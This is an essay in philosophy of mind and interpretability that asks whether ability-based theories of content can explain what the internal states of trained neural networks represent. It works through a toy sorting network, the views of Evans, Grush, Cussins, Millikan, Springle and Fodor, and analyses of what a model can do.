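# Ability-Based Accounts of Representation and the Content of Trained Neural Networks

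## What it means for a network state to have content

A theory of content is meant to explain why an internal state of a system is about one thing rather than another, or about anything at all. Philosophers developed most of these theories for mental states, such as believing that it is raining or seeing a cat. Ability-based theories are one family, and they explain a state's content by what the state lets its possessor do, or by how the rest of the system uses it. The same question now arises for trained neural networks. Researchers who study the internals of these networks often report that a state represents a part of speech, a position on a game board or the truth of a sentence. Such reports are hard to judge without an account of what representing involves.

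### Weights, activations and training

An artificial neural network is in effect a large formula with adjustable numbers. Its basic parts, called units, are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and, in most networks, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The last layer gives the output, which in a language model is a probability for each possible next piece of text. The layers in between are hidden, meaning that neither the input nor the desired output directly determines what their units should do.

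After training, a network's weights normally stay fixed, while its activations change with each input. A layer of a thousand units produces a thousand activations at a time, which we can picture as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in this space combines the units in fixed proportions. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single units might correspond to recognisable properties such as red or a vertical edge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers now suspect that networks spread such properties over many units, as directions almost at right angles to one another.

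Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones on a set of examples. For each weight w, a computer works out the slope of the loss L, that is, how fast the loss would rise if w grew a little. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. This is gradient descent, and training repeats it many times. In ordinary training, only the network's output enters the loss, so training shapes the hidden units without anyone deciding what, if anything, they should stand for.

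Machine learning uses the word "representation" in its own, very loose sense. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a well-known 2015 overview in which Yann LeCun and his co-authors defined deep learning as a kind of representation learning. In this usage, any pattern of hidden activations represents the input. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that a word this broad no longer picks out a useful theoretical kind, since every causal step between input and output would count as a representation.

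Explanations of a network's behaviour often rely on a more demanding use of "represent". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines the language model BERT wrongly marking the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher proposes that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. This is a claim about how the error came about, and it may be false. To test it, we need to know what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Knowing only that some activations occurred between the sentence and the verdict doesn't help us test it.

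### Vehicles, contents and three questions

The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries a content. The content is what the vehicle represents and, if the state is descriptive, the condition under which it is accurate. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be the activation of one unit or a direction in a layer. Harding cuts a network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns inputs into lists of activations, and a downstream part, which turns those lists into outputs. Harding takes the natural vehicle to be the pattern of activations at the cut across all the inputs of a task. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that besides descriptive contents, most theorists recognise imperative contents, which specify something to be done, and that one state may have both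 kinds at once.

Interpretability researchers usually speak of "features", but they confusingly use the word for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. In one place, features are things inside the network that weights connect; in another, they are the eyes and whiskers of a cat. Consistent usage requires choosing one meaning, and the more convenient one is the vehicle, a direction or unit that an interpretability method picks out. The whiskers are then at most the feature's content.

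We can ask whether a given state represents anything at all, which Martínez calls the status question. Most people would say no for a river pebble and probably yes for some of the activity in the brain's visual pathway, but many cases in between are unclear. We can also ask what the state represents. Place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, seem to represent places and not days of the week, but a theory should explain why. A third question is how anyone would find out. Harding insists that an account of representation for networks should be testable in principle, so that a claim about what some component represents can fail. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. An experimenter may show that a state strongly affects the output and still have several candidate contents to choose from.

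### Why correlation is not enough

A tempting answer to all three questions at once is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Information has an exact measure here. The mutual information between two variables X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise in learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. If smoke makes fire less surprising, smoke carries information about fire. The same holds of states inside a network, and one can often measure it.

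The first problem is that mutual information is symmetric, while representation need not be. I(X; Y) always equals I(Y; X), so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, but a map represents a city that does not represent the map. Correlations are also very easy to find. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but nobody would say that it represents the ink. This problem gets worse in larger networks. Landau and Keren cite a recent proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between activations and outside properties grows with model size. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this growth, many previously reported similarities between the internal states of different models disappeared.

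A deeper difficulty is explaining error. Suppose that seeing a dog causes state X in a person, and that seeing a fox in poor light sometimes does too. If X means whatever causes it, then X means dog or fox, and we cannot say, as we would like to, that the person mistook the fox for a dog. This is the disjunction problem, which took its best-known form in Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984). *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists other unwanted causes, including drugs, electrodes and the intermediate steps between the dog and the brain, such as the pattern of light on the retina. Since a dog normally produces X by way of that pattern, a causal theory must also explain why X means dog rather than the pattern.

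One reply is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, in good light and at a sensible distance. This rules out the fox but not the pattern on the retina, which is part of the causal chain even in good light. It also invites the suggestion that X means dog-in-good-light. Even if X does mean dog in good light, we still need to explain why it means dog at dusk, when the mistakes happen. According to the same survey, there is no generally agreed solution.

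Error matters this much because descriptive content is a standard that a state can fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The paper is the target, the thing that the state is meant to characterise on this occasion, but the content is cat. Misrepresentation is a mismatch of this kind, and many philosophers regard the capacity for it as essential to representation. A measure of correlation cannot capture this mismatch. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image and for a while reaches left for things on the right. It is natural to say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are, yet its states depend on the scene as tightly as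 anyone else's and carry just as much information about it.

### The interpretability tools

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. If it does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

In an intervention, an experimenter changes an internal state to see what changes downstream. For example, the experimenter may set an activation to zero, replace it with its value on another input, or push it along a chosen direction.

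A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers then examine which inputs activate each direction and try to identify the property, if any, that it corresponds to.

### A toy network

An invented network, far simpler than any in use, makes it possible to check what two of these tools deliver. It controls a machine that must put heavy objects in the left bin and light ones in the right. The machine has no scales. The network receives only an object's shape, s, which is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and its colour, c, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue. It has two hidden units and one output:

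h1 = s

h2 = c

y = 2·h1 + 0·h2

The object goes left when y is above 0 and right otherwise. In training, every square was heavy and every circle was light, but colour was independent of weight.

Gradient descent could arrive at the numbers 2 and 0. Write the output as y = a·h1 + b·h2, let the desired output be 2 for heavy objects and −2 for light ones, and let the two colours be equally common. Since heavy objects and squares coincided in training, the average squared error is (a − 2)² + b². Its slopes are 2(a − 2) for a and 2b for b, so small steps downhill carry a towards 2 and b towards 0 from any starting point. Colour did not help predict weight, so the output stopped depending on it. Reducing the loss did not require removing colour from h2, which still copies it.

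| Object | h1 | h2 | y | y with h2 flipped | y with h1 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Blue square | +1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Red circle | −1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

A probe on h2 can use the rule "red if h2 is above 0", which is right every time. But flipping the sign of h2 never changes the output, because the network multiplies h2 by zero when computing y. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in animals. A rat in a maze may have states from which one could easily decode the texture of the walls, even though the texture is irrelevant to finding the food. Being able to decode such a state does not show that the rat or the network uses it.

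Flipping the sign of h1 sends every object to the opposite bin, so h1 affects what the machine does. A probe could also decode shape from h1 perfectly. The flip reproduces the case of the prism glasses. If half the objects are squares, h1 carries exactly one bit of information about shape, and it still does after an experimenter reverses its sign for every input, even though the machine then gets every training object wrong.

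The unit h1 might represent that the object is square or that it is heavy, or it might be an instruction to send the object left. Heavy is a candidate because the task was to sort by weight and, in training, h1 was +1 for exactly the heavy objects. The training examples cannot distinguish between square and heavy, and the flip is compatible with all three readings. If a hollow, light square is placed on the belt, h1 takes the value +1 and the object goes left, which is the wrong bin. If h1 means heavy, it has misrepresented the object. If it means square, it is accurate, and the fault is in how the rest of the network responds to squares.

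A theory of content has to settle whether h1 is about weight or only about shape. Only shape ever reaches the network, which gives some support to the view that h1 must be about shape. But by the same reasoning no visual state would be about a cat, since only light reaches the eye. According to Martínez, a widely accepted constraint on theories of representation is that states should be able to have distant things as their contents, and not merely the last link in the chain that leads to them.

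### Looking downstream

Older theories explained content by resemblance. But a photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy just as well, and it is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Cases like this led philosophers towards causal theories, and the disjunction problem then showed how many causes there are to choose from. Some theorists still appeal to resemblance, but now between the structure of a whole set of internal states and the structure of some domain in the world, as between a map and a city.

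Ability-based theorists hold that a state's content depends on what the state enables once it has occurred: what its possessor can do by being in it, what another part of the system needs to be the case to use the state properly, or when the actions that the state guides succeed. Martínez illustrates the appeal of this idea with tree rings, which correlate well with a tree's age. A forester can read the rings, but nothing in the tree does, so they represent nothing to the tree. An account that emphasizes use can still include older ideas about information. Harding and Yetman both require that a state carry information about a property and that the system use that information.

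A theory that bases a state's content on what the state enables can also account for error. A state can occur when the circumstances that make it useful are absent, as h1 does with the hollow square, and the theory can treat that absence as a mismatch without first listing the state's causes. But the theorist then has to say what the state was enabling. In training, h1 let the machine sort by shape and thereby by weight, but the machine can sort the hollow square only by shape.

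## Explaining content by practical abilities

Suppose a dog hears a rustle in the grass and turns its head left. There are several claims about how the dog's abilities relate to what its auditory state is about, and a theorist may accept one and reject the rest.

The weakest claim is that abilities are evidence of content. The dog's turn gives us a reason to think it heard the sound as coming from the left. Nearly everyone accepts this claim, including people who think the dog's internal state is about that place for a different reason, such as the state's causal connection to the sound.

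Some theorists also hold that abilities are the right way to specify a content, that is, to state what it is. The dog knows nothing about angles, so "thirty degrees to the left" may misdescribe how the place appears to it, and "there, where it would turn its head" may be more accurate. But specifying something is different from explaining it. We can identify a house as the one you reach by turning left at the church, but that route doesn't explain why the house is there.

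A separate claim is that having a concept, a component of thoughts, is having an ability. To have the concept of a grasshopper is to be able to do something, such as tell grasshoppers from other insects. A person has such an ability for years, asleep or awake, so the claim does not yet explain why any particular state of the person represents a grasshopper.

The most ambitious claim is that abilities ground content. For example, a dog's state would be about a place because of what the state enables the dog to do. Practical-ability accounts claim that abilities specify content, that they ground it, or both. If abilities only specify the content of a neural network's activation, we first need another way to show that the activation has content.

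### Hearing where a sound comes from

Gareth Evans introduced the idea of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in 1982, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*. A state with such content represents the world in a way that does not depend on its subject's having the concepts needed to describe it. One of Evans's examples is hearing a sound as coming from somewhere. We would describe its position in egocentric terms, such as up, down, left, right or over there, which place the sound in relation to the hearer's body. In his 1985 essay "Molyneux's Question", which Grush quotes and develops in *Skill and Spatial Content*, Evans argued that egocentric terms get their meaning from complicated connections with the hearer's actions. Having the perceptual information, he wrote, "at least partly consists in being disposed to do various things".

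The essay's title refers to a question William Molyneux put to John Locke in the late seventeenth century. Could someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, tell them apart by sight alone on gaining vision? Locke thought not, and he may be right if each sense has its own kind of space, which we must learn from experience to match with the others. Evans thought that sight and touch both get their spatial content from the same skills, such as reaching, turning and tracking. On his view, a person who sees the cube and the sphere as laid out in space will be able to say which is which.

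The word "really" matters because Evans allowed that someone can be right about where a sound is without hearing it there. A person might work out the direction from the difference between the sound's arrival times at the two ears, and the sound might still have no spatial meaning for them. Grush builds on this contrast in what he calls the skill theory, which holds that a brain state can carry a content because it is part of what implements a skill. He separates this grounding claim from the question of what contents are and how best to characterise them.

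Grush illustrates what skills might add to information with an imaginary man called Fourier, who feels a slow electrical pulse as constant warmth that is greater when the pulse is faster. He hears a wailing siren as a steady note whose timbre depends on how fast the siren wails. Fourier can reliably tell one rate from another, so his states carry information about rate, and a probe could presumably recover it. But Grush holds that if Fourier can't nod in time with the siren, he doesn't perceive the pulsation at all. He is like someone who reads a pulse rate off a digital display but can't tap along with the heartbeat.

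Ruth Millikan, whose own work also makes use central to content, objected in 1991 to a similar example of Evans's. Evans was confident that a person born deaf, who had learned to apply "pulsating" to touches on the skin, would apply it correctly to tones on gaining hearing. Millikan suspected him of assuming that only something pulsating can represent pulsation, which confuses content with vehicle. The printed word "pulsating" represents pulsation without pulsating itself. Grush replies that touch and hearing share a set of skills, such as nodding along and anticipating the next beat, and that a subject can have them without anything in the vehicle pulsating. This seems to be a sound defence of Evans, though it leaves his prediction without experimental support.

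Grush's most persuasive case starts from a real device for blind people, the sonic guide, which sends out an inaudible tone and turns the echoes into audible sounds. More distant surfaces produce a higher pitch, and the difference in arrival time at the two ears indicates left or right. Grush imagines a woman, Toni, who has used the guide expertly since birth. On hearing middle C at a certain volume, Toni can turn to face an object or hit it with a dart, while anyone else who heard the same note would not know where to throw.

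Toni's skills may give the note its spatial content, but her history also differs from ours in another way, since in her life the pitch of these sounds has always varied with distance. A theorist who prefers information to abilities can say that this correlation gives the note its spatial content and that the skills result from it. We could decide between these explanations if we had a case of someone with the correlation and none of the skills, or the reverse. Grush discusses a man, Hugh, who lacks the skills. Since birth, Hugh has worn goggles that display moving shapes that he cannot affect, and Grush accepts that Hugh's visual experience would have no spatial content. But the goggles also cut Hugh off from the normal correlations between what he sees and what is around him, so his case does not decide between the explanations either.

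The skill theory does not require a subject to act, or even to be able to act at the moment. Someone whose eyes and body are paralysed can see a red light as being up there, provided the experience still calls on skills the person has. In *Skill theory v2.0*, Grush distinguishes forming dispositions to behave from a capacity for emulation, and makes the dispositions central to spatial content. The two visual systems hypothesis, which holds that separate brain pathways serve conscious seeing and the control of movement, may pose a difficulty. If so, the states that guide the hand may not be the ones that make up visual experience. In *Egocentric Spatial Representation in Action and Perception*, Briscoe (2008) assesses three main sources of evidence for the hypothesis and argues that, on the best interpretation, they are consistent with a constitutive link between action and the spatial content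 of experience.

### Cussins's case for connectionism

Normally, when we report what people believe, we use only concepts they have. It would be wrong to describe someone's belief that the car is in the driveway in terms of particle physics, even though the car is made of particles. This rule doesn't seem to hold for perception. Most of us can see that two close shades of red differ, even if the only concept we have for both is red. If we can't specify the content of such an experience with the subject's own concepts, we need another way to specify it.

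Cussins (1990), in *The connectionist construction of concepts*, drew on this problem to argue for a particular way of modelling the mind. Connectionism is the attempt to model thinking with neural networks. Classical cognitive science instead models thinking as operations on symbols according to rules. With some steps supplied from his wider position, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The right kind of computational model of the mind depends on a theory of representation.
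2. Classical cognitive science takes its theory of representation from logic, and so explains psychological phenomena by relations among concepts, and between concepts and the parts of a system that sense and move.
3. Experience has contents that a subject can have without the concepts needed to describe them, and we should specify these contents by what the subject can do in its environment.
4. Explanations that start from concepts leave such contents out, and take for granted the concepts whose origin they ought to explain.
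5. Connectionist networks, properly understood, do not work by operating on symbols that correspond one by one to concepts.
6. Connectionist models therefore belong with a psychology that starts from ability-based content and explains concepts as built out of it.

The contents in premise 3 present an environment in terms of the possibilities for action it offers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account separates full thoughts, which are true or false, from "proto-thoughts", which are only more or less successful. A proto-thought does not involve experience of an objective world. For example, a creature might use a proto-thought to find water every time without conceiving of the water as something that exists even when no one wants to drink it.

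Connectionism contributed a plausible mechanism for a creature whose contents are abilities, because a network can produce skilled behaviour without containing anything that looks like a concept. But in this scheme the creature has the experiences and acts on its surroundings, and the network is a description of what goes on inside it. The argument does not imply that a pattern of activations has a content because of what the network can do. That conclusion would require the further premise that the network itself is a subject with abilities in an environment, which is easier to believe of a network that steers a robot than of one that labels photographs.

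Premise 3 is also open to attack. Richard Heck pointed out in 2000 that "nonconceptual" may describe either a state or its content. I can see a shade without having a concept of it, but this shows only that I can be in the state without the concept. The state might still have the same type of content as a belief. José Luis Bermúdez has replied that we then need to know why believing requires the relevant concepts when seeing does not, and that a difference in content is the natural explanation.

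Someone who accepts that perception has nonconceptual content needs a further reason to specify that content in terms of abilities, as Cussins does. Christopher Peacocke specifies it without mentioning abilities, as the set of all ways of filling the space around a perceiver with surfaces that would make the perception correct. Peacocke's contents are accurate or inaccurate in the ordinary sense.

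One such reason may come from Cussins's *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought*. We can normally make sense of two exactly similar objects by imagining one on our left and one on our right, where we would act on them differently. Cussins imagines a "Fregean Angel", whose thought contains nothing subjective and who must therefore tell such objects apart by their places in a frame of reference covering the whole world. He thinks this is a bad ideal for human thought and looks for an account in which experience helps make objectivity possible. If he is right, abilities matter to thought about objects too, but this doesn't show that they ground its content.

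### Concepts as abilities to reidentify things

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the abilities view as holding that concepts are abilities rather than items in the mind. This is now a minority view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that researchers standardly treat concepts as mental representations. Millikan's *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) gives an unusually specific version of the abilities view, mainly for concepts of individuals, kinds and stuffs, such as one's mother, cats or milk. On Millikan's account, to have a concept of milk is to be able to reidentify milk when you encounter it in a different guise, so that you can use what you learned about it earlier.

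A child may recognize milk by its taste, its colour, the carton, or hearing someone say "milk". No particular method is essential, so a blind person and a sighted person can share the concept as long as both keep track of the same stuff. Such an ability can also fail by treating two things as one. If you have met the twins Judy and Trudy and think they are one woman, you will store what you learn about each of them together, and your concept will be confused.

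Reidentifying something requires more than sorting. A machine can put squares in one bin and circles in another without gathering any information about squares for later use. Millikan's view therefore suggests a demanding test for a network, namely whether it can use information from one encounter with a thing when it encounters that thing again. But this view is about having concepts. Millikan has a different theory of what gives a particular inner state its meaning, based on the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use the state.

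### Readiness to act

Contents based on abilities seem to succeed or fail, whereas descriptive contents are accurate or inaccurate. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, discusses a well-known reason to doubt that success implies accuracy. Tyler Burge argues that a perceptual system may serve its owner better because it is quite inaccurate. The human temperature sense is a possible example. If its function were to measure temperature, we would expect its response to rise in step with the external temperature. Kathleen Akins found that it does not, and argued that it registers how warmth or cold is affecting the body. She calls such senses "narcissistic".

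Burge looks for the source of accuracy in the perceptual constancies, which let us see a thing's size or shape as stable while the light reaching the eye changes. Springle thinks the evidence is weaker than Burge supposes. People asked how large a distant thing looks often give a size smaller than its true one. If asked how large it really is, they get it right or overestimate, which suggests that judgement has added something to what they see. In 1902 Franz Hillebrand reported that people had to spread two cords on a table apart with distance to make them look parallel. These findings count against the idea that we simply see objective sizes. But vision could still represent sizes and get them systematically wrong, so the findings alone don't show that visual states lack accuracy conditions.

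Springle instead gives perceptual states conditions of appropriateness. In later work, partly with co-authors, she calls such states *de agendo* representations. An animal has one when it is ready to act on something, and it represents the thing in terms of that action. An animal that can do nothing with an apple except eat it represents the apple as a target for eating. The readiness is appropriate if eating the apple would meet the need that eating serves, and not by luck. Otherwise the animal has misrepresented the apple, whether or not it takes a bite. Photographs and sentences are *de substituto* representations, which stand in for things we cannot act on directly. For example, a botanist can learn to recognise an orchid from a picture before travelling to see one. Pictures have accuracy conditions, but these matter because an accurate picture helps us act appropriately.

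This is a full grounding claim, since on her view a representation is about its target because the action is directed at it. It is also hard to apply to most trained networks, because the account explains representation by the intentional actions of whole agents with needs. As an example of vision built for action, Springle mentions surveillance systems that steer a camera to follow a person without recognising what they are following. It is far from obvious what a camera needs, so it is unclear whether even these systems have *de agendo* contents. One could relax the account by letting a designer's purpose take the place of a need, but the content would then depend on the designer.

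Carlotta Pavese also discusses practical representation in *Practical Representation*, but she uses abilities differently. Her subject is the mode of presentation, the way in which one represents something. For example, one can think of the same planet, Venus, as the morning star or as the evening star. Pavese compares the motor system, which turns an intention to grasp a bottle into commands to the muscles, to a set of electronic keyboards. On one keyboard, you press four keys to play four notes, while another has a button that plays all four at once. The keyboards produce the same tune from different basic commands. Similarly, practice joins several of a person's movements into a single unit that the motor system can call up with one command.

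A novice's and an expert's motor systems may therefore represent the same task in different ways because their basic abilities differ. Pavese says that we could describe how the keyboard works without calling its key combinations representations, and she argues separately that motor commands are representations. Her account explains how abilities shape a representation but leaves open whether abilities are what make something a representation.

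### Fodor's objections

Jerry Fodor thought that almost all twentieth-century philosophy of mind had mistakenly treated concepts as abilities. In *Having Concepts*, he argues against what he calls concept pragmatism, the view that having a concept is being able to sort things that fall under it from things that don't, or being ready to draw certain inferences. He prefers what he calls a Cartesian account, according to which having the concept DOG is just being able to think about dogs as dogs.

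Perhaps the most troublesome objection is that the account is circular. Suppose that Granny's favourite animals are all and only dogs. Anyone who can separate dogs from other animals can then separate Granny's favourites from the others by exactly the same movements, but the concept of a dog is not the concept of one of Granny's favourites. To pick out the right ability, we would have to say that the person sorts the animals *as dogs*, which assumes the concept we were trying to explain. Fodor notes that pragmatists disagree over whether one can describe the relevant know-how in purely behavioural terms. Such a description seems too coarse to tell the two concepts apart, but using terms such as "thinks of it as a dog" makes the account circular again.

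This circle is not a problem for a theorist who uses abilities only to specify contents, because that theorist does not claim to define content in other terms. A theorist who uses abilities to ground content has to avoid the circle. One way is to start with abilities that we can describe as relations between movements and surroundings. Evans's examples suit this approach, because we can measure whether a dog's head ends up pointing at the source of a rustle, or whether a nod keeps time with a siren, without saying what the dog or the person nodding has in mind.

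To tell a sorter of dogs from a sorter of Granny's favourites, we might ask what each would do if Granny came to prefer cats. The sorter of dogs would carry on as before, and the sorter of favourites would start picking out cats. Counterfactual tests like this can separate concepts that happen to apply to the same things, but not concepts that must apply to the same things, such as that of a flat, straight-sided figure with three sides and that of one with three angles. For those, the grounding theorist would have to find a difference in other abilities, say in counting sides as opposed to measuring angles, and hope that describing it doesn't presuppose content. Springle's more radical response is to explain intentional action by the needs it serves and representation by intentional action, so that action does not presuppose content. Fodor's critics have also defended pragmatism about concepts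 more generally, as Erenfryd (2021) does against the arguments of *Having Concepts*.

Fodor also insisted that concepts combine. The concept TREE makes the same contribution to the thought that this tree is tall as it does to the thought that some trees lose their leaves. Stainton and Viger (2000) list this among the conditions that Fodor places on any theory of concepts. Abilities often fail to combine in this way. You may be good at recognising typical pets and typical fish but bad at recognising typical pet fish, since a typical pet fish, such as a goldfish, is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

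An ability theorist can reply that perception doesn't have to meet this condition. Evans himself proposed the Generality Constraint, which is roughly that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G. The constraint applies to thoughts, and many philosophers use it to distinguish them from nonconceptual states. But a theory that avoids the objection this way must explain how thoughts that meet the constraint could arise from abilities that don't. Cussins tried to explain this in his 1990 essay "The Connectionist Construction of Concepts".

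Another reply could draw on Evans, who described the thought that *a* is F as the exercise of two separable capacities, one for thinking of *a* and one for grasping what it is to be F. On this description, combining concepts is combining abilities. Recognising typical examples is the wrong kind of ability, but some other kind could still be right. However, Evans's capacities are capacities to think, so anyone who uses them to ground content faces the circularity objection again.

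Fodor has a related argument about which abilities to count. If every inference a person would draw about trees helps to make up their concept of a tree, then no two people share that concept, since everyone has some odd beliefs about trees. If only some inferences count, we need a principled way to choose them, and Fodor thinks nobody has found one. Accounts based on skills don't rely on inferences, but they face a similar choice. Grush lists nodding in time, anticipating beats and comparing the phases of different rhythms, which leaves the question of whether someone must have all of these abilities to hear a rhythm. For concepts, Millikan answers that people may use different means as long as they keep track of the same thing. It is less clear what would have to stay the same for rhythms or places.

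The remaining objection is that ability theories get the order of explanation wrong. We want to say that the dog can turn towards the rustle because it hears where the rustle is. If hearing where it is just consists in being able to turn towards it, we have explained nothing. According to Fodor, pragmatists must hold that thought causes behaviour in the way that fragility causes a glass to break, even though thinking about a dog is an event that happens at a time. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, illustrates the objection with legs, which normally enable people to walk. Having legs is not the ability to walk, because a paralysed person has legs and can't walk. McGinn applies the same argument to Fodor, whose Cartesian account also makes having a concept an ability, namely the ability to think about something.

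The grounding theorist can distinguish vehicle from content. The vehicle is the state in the dog's brain, an event that causes the head to turn. The ability explains why that event is about a place, so the theorist doesn't have to identify the state with the ability. Grush states the skill theory this way, with the brain state as part of what implements the skill, much as legs are part of what implements walking.

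The remaining part of the objection is the worry that content itself explains nothing. If being about a place just means enabling the dog to turn there, we explain little by saying that the dog turned because of what its state was about. This worry is serious for a state that enables only one response, but weaker for a state that enables many. In an example from Evans, a blind man explores a chair with his hands, and the resulting state shows in where he points, where he reaches and whether he judges that there is a chair in front of him. By saying that the state is about the chair's position, we can connect these responses and predict new ones, such as where he will put down his coat.

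### When an ability fails

A person reaches for a cup and misses. The visual state may have represented the cup as too near, or it may have been right about the distance and the arm slipped or someone moved the cup during the reach. The ability fails in the same way each time, but only in the first case is it natural to say that the person misrepresented anything. Even when the visual state is wrong, the failure does not show what the error was. The state might have been wrong about the distance or the direction, or it might have represented a cup where there was only a picture of one. Success does not show that the state was accurate either, since two errors can cancel out and bring the hand to the cup.

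Conditions of appropriateness partly address this. An action is appropriate if it would meet the need when carried out successfully, so a slip of the arm does not count as misrepresentation. But a hungry animal's readiness to eat a wax apple is inappropriate. Has the animal misrepresented the wax as an apple, as food, or as something that will stop its hunger? One can answer that there is nothing more to say, because the state has no descriptive content and presents the wax only as a thing to eat.

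That answer is consistent, but it gives up the kind of content that interpretability researchers usually want. In the case where BERT was proposed to have taken "waltzes" for a verb, the most we could say on a purely practical reading is that some state of BERT disposed it to give the wrong verdict on the sentence, which we already knew from the verdict. A description of the ability, however detailed, does not show that the state was mistaken about a part of speech. To show that, we have to pick out one of the many conditions on which a correct verdict depended and explain why the state's correctness depended on that one in particular.

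## What it means for a trained network to be able to do something

If a state has its content because of what it lets its possessor do, there must be a fact about what the possessor can do. This fact is easy to establish for the dog that turns towards a rustle. But a language model may answer a question wrongly, then correctly once the user rewords it, and then correctly under either wording after a little more training. Anyone who wants to base the model's contents on its abilities has to decide whether the model could answer the question all along.

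### The conditional analysis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the distinction between general and specific ability with a tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a racquet and ball, since nothing prevents her from serving then. She has only the general ability when she is miles from a court and without a racquet.

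Kadri Vihvelin calls an ability narrow if it depends only on its possessor's internal constitution, so that exact duplicates share it, and wide if it also depends on the possessor's surroundings. The toy sorting machine has a narrow ability to sort by shape. Its ability to sort by weight is wide, because an identical machine in a factory where the circles were heavy would lack it. A theorist who grounds content in abilities has to choose between narrow and wide ones, since narrow abilities favour the reading on which h1 is about shape, while wide abilities allow it to be about weight.

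The best-known theory of ability is the conditional analysis:

S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

This analysis gives the right answer in many ordinary cases, but Keith Lehrer described someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, so the conditional is true, but he is unable to touch them. The analysis also fails in the other direction. A good golfer who tries to make an easy putt and misses was presumably still able to make it.

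One reply is that the golfer lacked only the specific ability to make that putt. Romy Jaster's "success view" is a more direct reply. On a simplified version, people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to exercise it, so one miss doesn't show that the golfer lacks it. Lehrer's example is harder. Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that someone can do A if there is some practically available action such that, if they tried to do it, they would do A. But as the encyclopedia points out, they don't explain why taking a red sweet is available to most of us and not to Lehrer's man.

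Perhaps the trouble lies with conditionals rather than abilities. A crystal glass stuffed with packaging is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if struck. Philosophers say the packaging masks its fragility. Some of them, the "new dispositionalists", therefore analyse an ability as a disposition to do something when trying to, without reducing the disposition to a simple conditional. Vetter and Jaster argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that this account still has some of the conditional analysis's problems.

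### Trying without intentions

All these theories mention trying or intending, which a language model may be unable to do. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) keeps the conditional but replaces trying with something an experimenter can test.

They begin by separating the model from its background conditions. The model is the function that takes a list of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and gives a score to each possible next token. Almost everything else is a background condition, including how software cuts text into tokens, how it picks a token from the scores, any hidden instructions or content filters, and the prompting strategy, which turns a problem such as the pair (23, 34) into a question such as "What is 23 + 34?" These conditions are like the lighting in a room where someone is judging whether vases are forgeries,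 since a person who fails in bad light may still have the skill.

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as success, the analysis runs:

A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing X across problems when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

The evaluator keeps the background conditions fixed while varying the problems, and may then repeat the test under other conditions. To find out what a model can do in a particular product, the evaluator also keeps fixed whatever the users can't change, which often leaves only the prompt to vary.

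The clause about explanation excludes lucky successes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The correct answer is not evidence that the model can add. In Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, an output is directed at X if it changes when we change the input in ways that matter to X, and stays the same when we change it in ways that don't. If we replace 23 with 24, the model will still output 57, so it wasn't adding. Now suppose the user had told the model to answer with a random number between 50 and 60, and it happened to produce 57. If we replaced the plus sign with the word "plus", the output would probably change even though the sum is the same.

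Researchers already run tests of this kind. BERT once scored highly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that the scores came largely from three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did much worse on sentences where the rules gave wrong answers. Harding and Sharadin would count its earlier successes as coincidental. Their protocol discards outputs that fail the test for trying and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest.

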